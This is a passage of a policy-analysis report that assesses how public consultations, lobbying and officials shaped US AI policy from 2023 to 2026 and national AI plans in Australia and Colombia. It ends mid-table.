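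Documents released in 2026 added detail about how Matheny, while working at the White House in 2021 and 2022, recruited Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded. The centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and helped write the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

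The gifts, the placements and RAND's help are well documented, but the claim that Open Philanthropy used them to steer the order is an inference based on weak evidence. None of these accounts identifies a clause that the foundation requested. The *Washington Examiner* itself points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. That support could still give the donors' views more weight in government, even if they never asked for anything.

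### How comments changed the agency guidance

Days after the signing, OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2023), released a draft of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* for public comment. The consultation ran from 2 November to 5 December and drew 208 submissions. OMB issued the final version on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order. It also published a summary of the comments with its responses, which is unusual for instructions to agencies. OMB (2024) wrote there that the guidance "incorporates many of the perspectives and suggestions" it had received.

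Rights groups liked much of the draft guidance. The Leadership Conference (2023), a civil-rights coalition, listed elements that "should not be diluted", starting with the principle that agencies must show AI to be safe before they use it. The final guidance kept strong protections. When AI affected people's rights, agencies had to monitor it for discrimination and stop using it if they could not fix the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. They also had to tell people about adverse decisions and offer human review.

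EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* lists several changes that OMB made after the consultation:

- Agencies had to report more about waivers, which let them use AI without following the minimum practices.
- They had to disclose custom AI code and models.
- They had to give people a prominent and accessible way to opt out of AI decisions.
- OMB recommended extra safeguards for biometric identification, but didn't require them. EPIC had long wanted a ban.

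The waiver change matches a concern that several groups shared. CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), a joint list from that January, raised the issue of agencies exempting uses from the minimum practices and cited comments by CDT, EPIC and the Center for American Progress.

Commenters had less success on national security. They told OMB that its definition of a national-security system was too broad and that agencies could use a trivial security purpose to avoid the rules. But the order had already excluded such systems, so OMB could at most have narrowed the definition.

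There is moderate evidence that comments from rights groups changed the guidance. The draft shows what OMB originally intended, the changes followed the consultation, and OMB credited the commenters. But OMB credited them only in general terms, and other federal agencies could also comment on drafts in private, so some of the changes may have come from those agencies.

### The consultation on open-weight models

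The order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers can't withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards, but researchers and small companies benefit from studying and adapting it. The department had 270 days to consult and send the president a report with recommendations.

Aaronson and Moreno studied this consultation alongside two in other countries. The department's telecommunications agency ran it from 20 February to 27 March 2024. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Of the 326 comments, 241 (74 per cent) came from individuals, 81 of them anonymous. Companies sent 30, universities and think tanks 25, and trade associations nine. Although most comments came from individuals, Aaronson and Moreno found little sign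 of targeted outreach to the general public, and concluded that most respondents already had a stake in the debate over open models.

Six days before the consultation closed, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns", without saying what they were. The final report came out in July. Aaronson and Moreno write that it mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments had influenced it.

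The report advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being and recommended monitoring their risks. The anonymous commenters had strongly favoured open models, so they largely got what they wanted. This is only weak evidence that their comments made a difference, because the agency didn't explain how it used them. Companies that release open models and many researchers also wanted this result.

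### What survived the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). It had lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to write an AI action plan.

The different parts of Biden's order fared differently:

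- **Reporting on large models.** The revocation removed the instruction on which this duty rested.
- **Guidance for agencies.** AGORA's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, marks the 2024 guidance as defunct. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with a memo that kept the chief AI officers and some minimum practices for "high-impact" uses.
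- **Model testing.** The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to do much of the testing work. It survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **The 10²⁶ threshold.** California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same number.

CAISI probably lasted because it had support outside the Biden White House. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026), although a conservative think tank still considered it underfunded. Its work also suited the new administration. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised its work with leading AI companies and its research comparing Chinese models with American ones. The office also cited a June 2026 newspaper report that the White House was reining CAISI in, so even congressional funding did not make it fully secure.

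RAND researchers warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quotes, that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. Charities have particular reason to heed this warning, because US tax rules give them the most freedom to work on policies that a new president can cancel in a day.

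## The 2025 US AI Action Plan

President Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, and the White House released it on 23 July. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) drafted the plan. It had perhaps 30 staff and controlled no budget. The plan is advisory, but Trump signed three binding orders on the day of its release to put parts of it into effect.

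### The request and who answered it

On 6 February, OSTP asked the public for ideas for the plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) set a deadline of 15 March, limited responses to 15 pages, and listed about twenty possible topics, from chips to export controls. It gave the plan's purpose as sustaining "America's AI dominance" and keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back, so a group that wanted more regulation was arguing against the premise of the consultation.

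Officials promised to take comments "into consideration". Respondents had to let the government reuse their text "without attribution", so a drafter could copy a paragraph without naming its source.

In April the government published 10,068 responses, about 30 times as many as the 2024 consultation on open-weight models drew. Officials had first removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions, according to *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a page run by NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses.

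About 93 per cent of the responses (9,313) came from individuals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, found that roughly 95 per cent of these were about copyright, and many respondents worried about the effects on artists. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) describes over 90 per cent of the individual responses as extremely short, negative and without substance. Around 40 per cent were anonymous or signed with an obvious pseudonym. The other 755 responses came from companies, trade associations, non-profits, universities, and state and local bodies.

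### Three analyses of the responses

*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify every response. The model identified the type of sender and picked two of six "worldviews", such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" or "national security hawk". The researchers had first compared its labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99 per cent of sender types and 85 per cent of worldviews, though both could be wrong where they agreed. The researchers also read 45 submissions closely.

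They discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". The last category is much broader than usual, since it includes individuals, trade associations, and companies outside the technology industry, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan. At least nine in ten of its responses must have come from individuals, so the worldview totals for "civil society" mostly describe people who wrote in about copyright.

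The category also obscures disagreements found in the close reading. The Leadership Conference, the civil-rights coalition, wanted legally enforceable bias audits, while Johnson & Johnson wanted voluntary standards. The paper's instructions to the model may also have skewed the worldview results. Comments that stressed American leadership in international competition counted as hawkish, but the government had asked respondents how to sustain American dominance.

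IFP counted recommendations instead of respondents. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions of 721 organisations, then sorted them by topic and by the agency that would have to act. They included 1,129 on infrastructure, 662 on talent and education, 605 on gathering evidence of AI's risks, and 194 on export controls. Developers of frontier models tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided civil rights and evidence of risks. IFP published the results as a searchable database, so readers can check how many groups made the same request. IFP had also submitted its own recommendations (IFP, 2025).

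Both analyses came out before the plan, so neither could include a comparison of the comments with the result. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) later made that comparison. It sorted the plan's actions into those that matched a major trend in the 755 organisations' comments and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. It also listed common requests that the plan left out. This is a rough form of preference attainment. IAPP gives few numbers, so readers can't tell whether "numerous organizations" means 50 or 500.

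### What the plan took up and what it left out

The table combines IAPP's findings with the text of the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Subject | Common request from organisations | The plan |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | More power and better infrastructure | Faster permits, federal land for data centres and a stronger grid |
| Workforce | AI education and retraining | Training programmes, tax guidance for employers and a research hub on AI and jobs |
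| NIST, the standards agency | Keep its voluntary risk-management framework, or expand its role | Many new tasks for NIST, and a revised framework |
| State AI laws | From industry: replace them with federal rules | Agencies should limit some funding to states whose AI rules would make it less effective |
| Copyright | Protection for creators, or freedom to train models | Nothing |
| Privacy | A national privacy law | Nothing |
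| High-risk uses | Guardrails based on risk | No guardrails, but more work on evaluating AI systems |

The matches on energy and workforce are weak evidence of influence, because the administration was already acting on both. Before the plan came out, Trump had set up a National Energy Dominance Council and started to change environmental reviews, and the Energy Department had identified 16 possible federal sites for data centres. In April, Trump had also signed two orders on AI education and skilled trades. The consultation had closed by then, so comments could have affected the orders, but none of the three analyses includes evidence that they did.

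Many organisations wanted to keep NIST's framework because companies already found it workable. The plan only partly matches this, since it relies heavily on NIST but directs the agency to delete the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Copyright is the clearest case of comments failing to get anything into the plan, even though nearly 9,000 individuals wrote about it. Organisations were divided. The News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, wanted licensing agreements, while OpenAI called the freedom to train on copyrighted work a "matter of national security", as Just Security, a law and policy site, reported. The request had listed intellectual property as a topic, so the drafters can't simply have overlooked it. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump said that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits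 innovation. The artists' comments may have helped keep that position out of the written plan, but there is no evidence that they did.

The plan also contains no legislative proposals, which would explain why it doesn't call for a privacy law. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of guardrails, since agencies could have adopted some under their existing powers, at least for the government's own use of AI.

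IAPP identifies several priorities in the plan that few organisations had raised. The best known is the campaign against "woke AI", under which the government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Two others are a request that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work, and a review of past Federal Trade Commission investigations and orders that might burden AI companies.

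IAPP says the plan's emphasis on export controls also went beyond the comments. But most of the 194 recommendations that IFP counted on this subject were for stronger or more effective controls. Although the administration may have given export controls a higher priority than most respondents did, the plan includes two measures that respondents recommended: location features for chips and more help from intelligence agencies in enforcing the rules.

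### How the main drafter used the comments

*Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, a statement from the think tank R Street on the day of the release, calls the plan "the product of" the request for information. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, says the comments submitted in response played a smaller role.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that Ball joined OSTP in mid-April, a month after the consultation closed. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that by late April the draft was about 75 per cent similar to the published version. He had done most of the research behind it before he joined the White House.

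He still read many of the comments and found a few "extremely useful", such as a set of specific, practical suggestions about power for data centres that helped him get up to speed on the subject. Groups representing dairy farmers raised points he had never considered, but their comments didn't change the text. He wanted a section on agriculture but didn't find enough measures he was confident in. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he said that officials had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the public to keep the plan short and focused.

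Ball's interview with *Statecraft* is moderate evidence that comments helped shape the section on energy. He was the official best placed to know, he had left the government by then, and he volunteered that most of his research came from elsewhere. But he didn't name the commenters or any clause they had changed, so his account doesn't show that any particular organisation influenced the section.

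Federal agencies could change the text more directly. Over about two and a half months, Ball sent each agency the sections that concerned it and negotiated the wording, in what he described as 20 to 40 parallel processes. Some recommendations became narrower because an agency lacked staff or money. Other White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before its release. A sentence that resembles a public comment may therefore have come from an agency official.

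### Tracing proposals into the text

True Ventures, a venture capital firm, made one of the requests that most closely matches the plan. Carvão and colleagues report that the firm proposed an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" through which companies could pool intelligence on cyber threats. The plan recommends that the Department of Homeland Security set up a center with the same name.

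The evidence that True Ventures prompted the new centre is weak. The administration already favoured sharing information of this kind, and the plan cites a June 2025 cybersecurity order in connection with reporting AI vulnerabilities. However, the plan cites no earlier decision to create the centre, which seems to have been new. The shared name is not very distinctive, because banks and electricity companies have long had "information sharing and analysis centers", and anyone who wanted one for AI would probably have chosen the same name. True Ventures also made a more unusual request, for a "SAFETY Act for AI" that would limit companies' liability, and the plan does not include it.

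The Center for Democracy and Technology, a rights group, made a broader request, urging the administration to ensure that America "remains a home for open model development" (CDT 2025, quoted in Just Security). It argued that restricting open models would cede leadership to foreign adversaries, and it wanted voluntary standards for developing such models safely. The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release and calls for "leading open models founded on American values". Its section on open models doesn't mention safety standards.

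CDT got most of what it asked for, but it was not asking for a change in policy. The Commerce Department had already advised against restricting open-weight models in 2024, under President Biden, and the Trump administration had listed open-source development among the topics it asked for input on. Meta, IBM and two security think tanks made similar arguments. The evidence that CDT made a difference is weak, and the outcome looks more like the result of a joint push by groups that disagree about much else.

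The plan also recommends investing in automated laboratories that scientists can use through the cloud. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said this was "in line with" his submission (FAI). The plan cites no earlier order on such laboratories. The foundation had an unusual connection to the drafting through Ball, who rejoined it when he left the government in August. That connection makes it harder to credit the submission with the recommendation, because Ball could have brought the idea with him or reached it independently.

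The plan proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI models, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI safety groups could count this as a gain. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had submitted its own recommendations, called it "great to see" (IAPS). The Federation of American Scientists had also argued for more research on interpretability, or how to explain what a model does and why (FAS). IFP found that defence funding for this kind of work was a recurring theme in the comments.

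But "explainability" was already on the government's list of topics in February. The *Statecraft* interviewer also recalled that Ball had published a roadmap the previous November for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, so Ball had his own reasons to include the programme. The evidence that any one safety group got it included is weak.

Anthropic also got a narrower version of its proposal, which was to audit the whole government and "systematically identify" every task involving text, images, audio or video that AI could help with. The plan calls for a list of tasks to automate only at the Defense Department. Wider use of AI in government was already official policy, and the department may have wanted such a list anyway, so the overlap is also weak evidence of influence.

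### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The most detailed count comes from the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which checked the public record up to 27 August 2026. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations:

| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Completed, in the sense that an agency had published or set up what the plan called for | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
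| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The last group may include work that agencies have done in secret, particularly on national security, so it isn't a count of failures. The "completed" label is also weak evidence of results. Agencies made the most progress where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document or opening a programme, and the least where they needed construction, money from Congress or agreements with companies and foreign governments.

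Some services were operating. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had given agencies several ways to buy and test commercial AI systems. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports that the military's AI platform, launched in December 2025, had more than 1.5 million users by June. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published evaluations of several Chinese models, though it isn't clear how other agencies use them.

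The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of cloud laboratories, $380 million of which is its own money. This proposal, which the Foundation for American Innovation welcomed, has therefore progressed further than most.

Progress on infrastructure was slower. Two data-centre projects had entered a federal fast track for permits, and the Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for its first round and announced about $1.9 billion to upgrade power lines. The Wilson Center found no completed data centres or new power supply attributable to the plan, and no evidence yet of shorter permitting times. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its programme for exporting American AI but had not publicly named any winners.

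At least two recommendations had no visible result. The government had not set up the proposed market where start-ups and academics could buy computing power on flexible terms, or a way for companies that make synthetic DNA to warn each other about suspicious customers.

The administration did more to meet industry's request for federal rules in place of state AI laws after the plan than in the plan itself. An order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying state laws the administration might challenge, and tied that process to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to bring the cases. In March the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws but leave others in place, including those that protect children. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, had all asked for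 federal pre-emption in their 2025 comments. The comments alone don't show that any of these groups changed the White House's position, because much of industry made the same request and the White House had already backed a failed attempt in Congress to block state AI rules.

The administration has partly moved away from the plan on security. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reported in July that the White House's response to AI-related vulnerabilities had "veered from that policy document" and unsettled markets. A separate 2026 executive order deals with frontier models.

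## The 2026 US executive order on frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after cancelling the signing of an almost identical draft. That draft leaked, so outsiders can compare the two versions, which is rarely possible with White House orders. It is harder to tell who caused the changes, because most of the people who described the negotiations to reporters were anonymous.

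### What the order provides

Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending the government's own computers. It also directs the Treasury to form a "clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 covers frontier models.

Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, had 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final determination but must consult other officials.

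The order does not publicly define the term. Under President Biden's revoked 2023 order, a developer could tell from its own training records whether it had passed 10²⁶ operations, but now it has to ask the government. The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The 30-day period ends with the release to partners, although many news reports describe it as ending with public release. A developer that gave the government access on 1 March could let a partner, such as a bank, use the model from 31 March, and the public would get it later. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, or define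 who can be a partner.

Nothing in section 3 lets the government block a model's release. The section's last clause bars officials from using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but does not affect the powers they have under other laws.

### Who took part in the drafting

Plans for the order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find security flaws in the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the model, according to Fortune (2026).

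The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House unit led by Sean Cairncross, handled the talks with industry. In late April it met once with technology and cybersecurity companies and once with trade associations, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic later commented on the wording and said what they could not accept, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The report's unnamed source also said that the office's lawyer asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements and that the draft skipped the inter-agency process.

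None of these accounts mentions a meeting with a civil-society organisation. Presidents have no duty to consult anyone before signing an order, so the groups that wanted stricter rules had to make their case in public. On 18 May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, organised by the conservative group Humans First. The signatories wanted compulsory testing and government approval of powerful models. They included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which had pressed in Brussels for outside assessment of models.

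Officials disagreed among themselves too. The table sets out the reported positions, with the kind of evidence for each.

| Who | What they wanted | Signed order | Evidence for their position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First and its allies | Compulsory tests and government approval | Refused | Public letter |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official | Tighter restrictions on models like Mythos | Mostly refused | Unnamed officials |
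| Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff | Voluntary early access for the government | Granted | Unnamed officials |
| David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser | A more hands-off approach | Partly granted | Unnamed officials |
| Technology companies | Access for 14 days instead of 90 | Partly granted: 30 days | Unnamed sources |

### The cancelled signing

The White House called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, say the episode showed that the administration had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI.

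Trump explained on the record that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, without naming them, and thought it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Unnamed officials said Sacks had phoned him to warn that a voluntary review could later become compulsory.

The role of other technology leaders is disputed. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both spoke to Trump between the evening before and the morning of the signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Musk and Meta deny having influenced the decision, and both say in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP story, that the conversations took place only after Trump had decided. The industry was not united, since OpenAI supported the order, according to an unnamed person quoted by Semafor.

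### What changed between the drafts

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the May draft in full. The draft would have given the government access for up to 90 days, which the signed order cut to 30. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR found only one other notable difference, which was that the signed order added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

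On a preference attainment scale where 90 days is 0 per cent and the 14 days that companies reportedly wanted is 100 per cent, the result scores 79 per cent. This overstates the change, because companies could refuse access altogether under either version.

An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with the shorter window, the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models. The source also said that he and Ryan Baasch, an economic official, had pushed for the clause against licensing. Of these, only the shorter window was new. The leaked May draft was already voluntary and restricted to covered frontier models, and its clause against licensing was word for word the same. Sacks may have won these points earlier, but his intervention on 21 May can't have produced them.

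WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal, and that executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the new version after a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone, because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

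There is moderate evidence that Sacks and the companies together got the window shortened. The draft shows the length officials had planned, the companies objected to that specific number, and Sacks had direct access to the president. The evidence is not stronger because all the accounts of the negotiation come from unnamed people, so outsiders can't tell whether the accounts are independent. There is weak evidence that any one company was decisive.

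Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for industry. He thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

Section 3 resembles at least one proposal from outside government. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the 2025 action plan, and Kevin Frazier had called for a "kick the tires" period before the release of a frontier model. The resemblance is weak evidence that they influenced the order, because officials had a closer precedent. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already had agreements with several companies to test their models before release.

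### From the order to a secret framework

Within weeks, the government used its other powers to put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls, imposed in June, effectively took the models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

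The Center for American Progress argues that the controls implicitly threatened every other developer and that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. The controls did show companies what the government could do to them. But the idea that OpenAI cooperated for that reason is an inference, and if Semafor's source is right, the company had supported the order before the controls existed.

Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

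The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for voluntary access. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)). The next day White House staff went over the framework with companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House had no plans to publish it. The order doesn't require publication.

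Companies outside the meeting therefore did not know which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the attendees agreed to the arrangement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. The Next Web argues that classified tests and an undisclosed threshold act as a gate that companies can't publicly challenge.

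There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since attackers could learn from a published test which abilities the government worries about, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. That argument doesn't apply to the framework's rules on confidentiality or on who may become a trusted partner, because publishing them would reveal little about the tests.

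As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed safety standards that are also voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026).

### The Federation's proposal

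The order tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the tests, so they could still improve the process without a new signature. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science policy, proposed two changes. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, recommends that:

- the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision
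- NIST, the standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do, in consultation with the NSA and CISA

Liu's main argument for assessors is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. This is partly right, because the director makes the final determination, but the Treasury and CISA help develop the tests, and the order requires consultation with several other officials. A stronger argument is that all of these people work for the government and nobody outside it has a formal role in checking the result.

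The proposed assessors would fill only part of that gap. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Federation counts their "existing working relationships" with the agencies as an advantage. Such a centre could catch a badly designed test, but it would have less reason to tell its sponsor that a designation was unjustified. The public still wouldn't see its findings.

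The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money, but calls this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This addresses the money better than the time, which depends on what the assessors would check. They could check the tests before a model arrived without delaying anyone, but checking each model could create a backlog. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If each assessment took two weeks, a single team would be busy for twelve of those thirteen weeks. Several centres could share the work, but a developer that found the process too slow could decline to take part.

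Secrecy is a smaller obstacle. More people would handle classified tests and unreleased models, which raises the risk of a leak, though the centres already do secret work. Publishing criteria for partners would pose almost no security risk, because a rule such as "operates a regional power grid" doesn't disclose how the NSA tests a model. It would also make favouritism easier to spot. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that choosing partners gives officials "a lever to pick winners and losers", since companies without early access may be less prepared for new attacks. Officials could still favour some companies under published criteria, because several could meet them and only some might get access, so the government would also have to explain its choices.

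The second recommendation is therefore better for its cost, and the first would work best if the assessors reviewed the tests in advance. Neither has had a visible effect so far.

### The December 2025 order on state laws

Before Trump's earlier order against state AI laws, companies such as Google and OpenAI had sought federal rules to override state ones, whereas in May 2026 some of them wanted the federal government to hold back. State officials from both parties opposed overriding state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. The White House did not publish a draft of the earlier order for comment, and if officials consulted companies or states in private, they have released no record of it. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law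 firm Pillsbury (2026).

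## National AI plans in Australia, Colombia, Canada and the United Kingdom

The governments of Australia, Colombia and Canada invited public comments on their AI policies, unlike the White House with its June 2026 order. The United Kingdom invited comments on copyright but not on its national plan. These consultations make it easier to see what people in these countries asked for, though it is harder to tell what officials did with the comments.

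### Australia and Colombia compared

Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in Australia and Colombia with the American consultation on open-weight models. The rows of this table are the five questions they asked about each.

| Question | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| How and when did the government ask for comments? | Online, 1 June to 4 August 2023, plus 12 roundtables and town halls | Through a Google form, 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
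| What background material did it provide? | A discussion paper and related documents | A draft "roadmap", released two days before the consultation opened but not attached to the call for comments |
| Did it try to reach a broad range of people? | Government websites and the 12 events, which drew 549 participants | Posts on the ministry's website and social media |
| Who responded? | 510 submissions, 447 of them public: individuals 36 per cent, companies 24, universities and think tanks 15, non-profits 14, trade associations 7, others 4 | 73 responses: academia 58 per cent, private sector 25, public bodies 11, civil society 4, others 3 |
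| Did it show that it had used the comments? | An interim response matched concerns to measures | The final roadmap credited the comments but did not mark any changes |

Australia and Colombia both received very few submissions to their consultations. Australia received about one for every 50,000 inhabitants and Colombia about one for every 700,000. Only three of Colombia's respondents were civil-society organisations. Australia's turnout may have been higher because its consultation overlapped with bad publicity from a royal commission's report on Robodebt, a scheme that had unlawfully used automated methods to reclaim welfare payments.

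The researchers then placed each government on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation. Its five levels are inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At the "empower" level, the public makes the final decision. The researchers added two levels after "consult": "acknowledge", for governments that recognise the comments they received, and "responsive", for those that act on them. They found that all three governments had reached "acknowledge" but not "responsive".

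That verdict fits poorly with their own account of Australia. Some submissions had urged specialised oversight of AI, and in January 2024 the government responded by setting up a temporary expert group to help design "guardrails", or safety requirements. Many respondents had wanted experts and the public to keep working together, and the government promised to explore a permanent advisory body. It also replied to points from specific respondents, including the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.

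Aaronson and Moreno may have discounted Australia's expert advisory group because such a group changes how a government makes policy more than the policy itself. But by treating Australia and Colombia as equal, they obscure a real difference. Australians could read how officials understood their submissions and planned to respond, while Colombians could not. Officials linked the Australian submissions to the interim response, which is moderate evidence that the submissions influenced it, though officials might have planned the expert group without them.

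### Colombia's six days

Colombia's science ministry published its final roadmap on 12 February 2024, six days after comments closed. There were three full working days in between.

Officials had enough time to read 73 responses, so the timing doesn't prove that they ignored them. But they had very little time to rethink the policy, check a new version with other departments and get it approved. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry leaders before it released the draft, so it had probably settled the main choices by then.

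When the researchers asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied by email in May 2025 that its technical team had "carefully analyzed" them and incorporated relevant contributions. It said the exercise was meant to validate and enrich the proposals. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content.

The evidence that the consultation changed anything important is therefore weak. It may have led to minor edits, which a line-by-line comparison of the two versions would reveal. That comparison wouldn't show which respondent prompted an edit, because the form made it hard to match comments to organisations.

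### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia's interim response was a poor guide to what the government would do. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They largely matched the EU's high-risk duties, including those on risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The temporary expert group, which had recommended guardrails, stopped work at the end of that month.

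The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 without them. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a "major reversal". IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* describes a shift in the strategy's focus from safety to investment, with Australia building on its existing laws. Soon afterwards the government also abandoned the permanent advisory body it had set aside money for in its 2024 budget.

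| Measure | Outcome | Who had argued for what |
|---|---|---|
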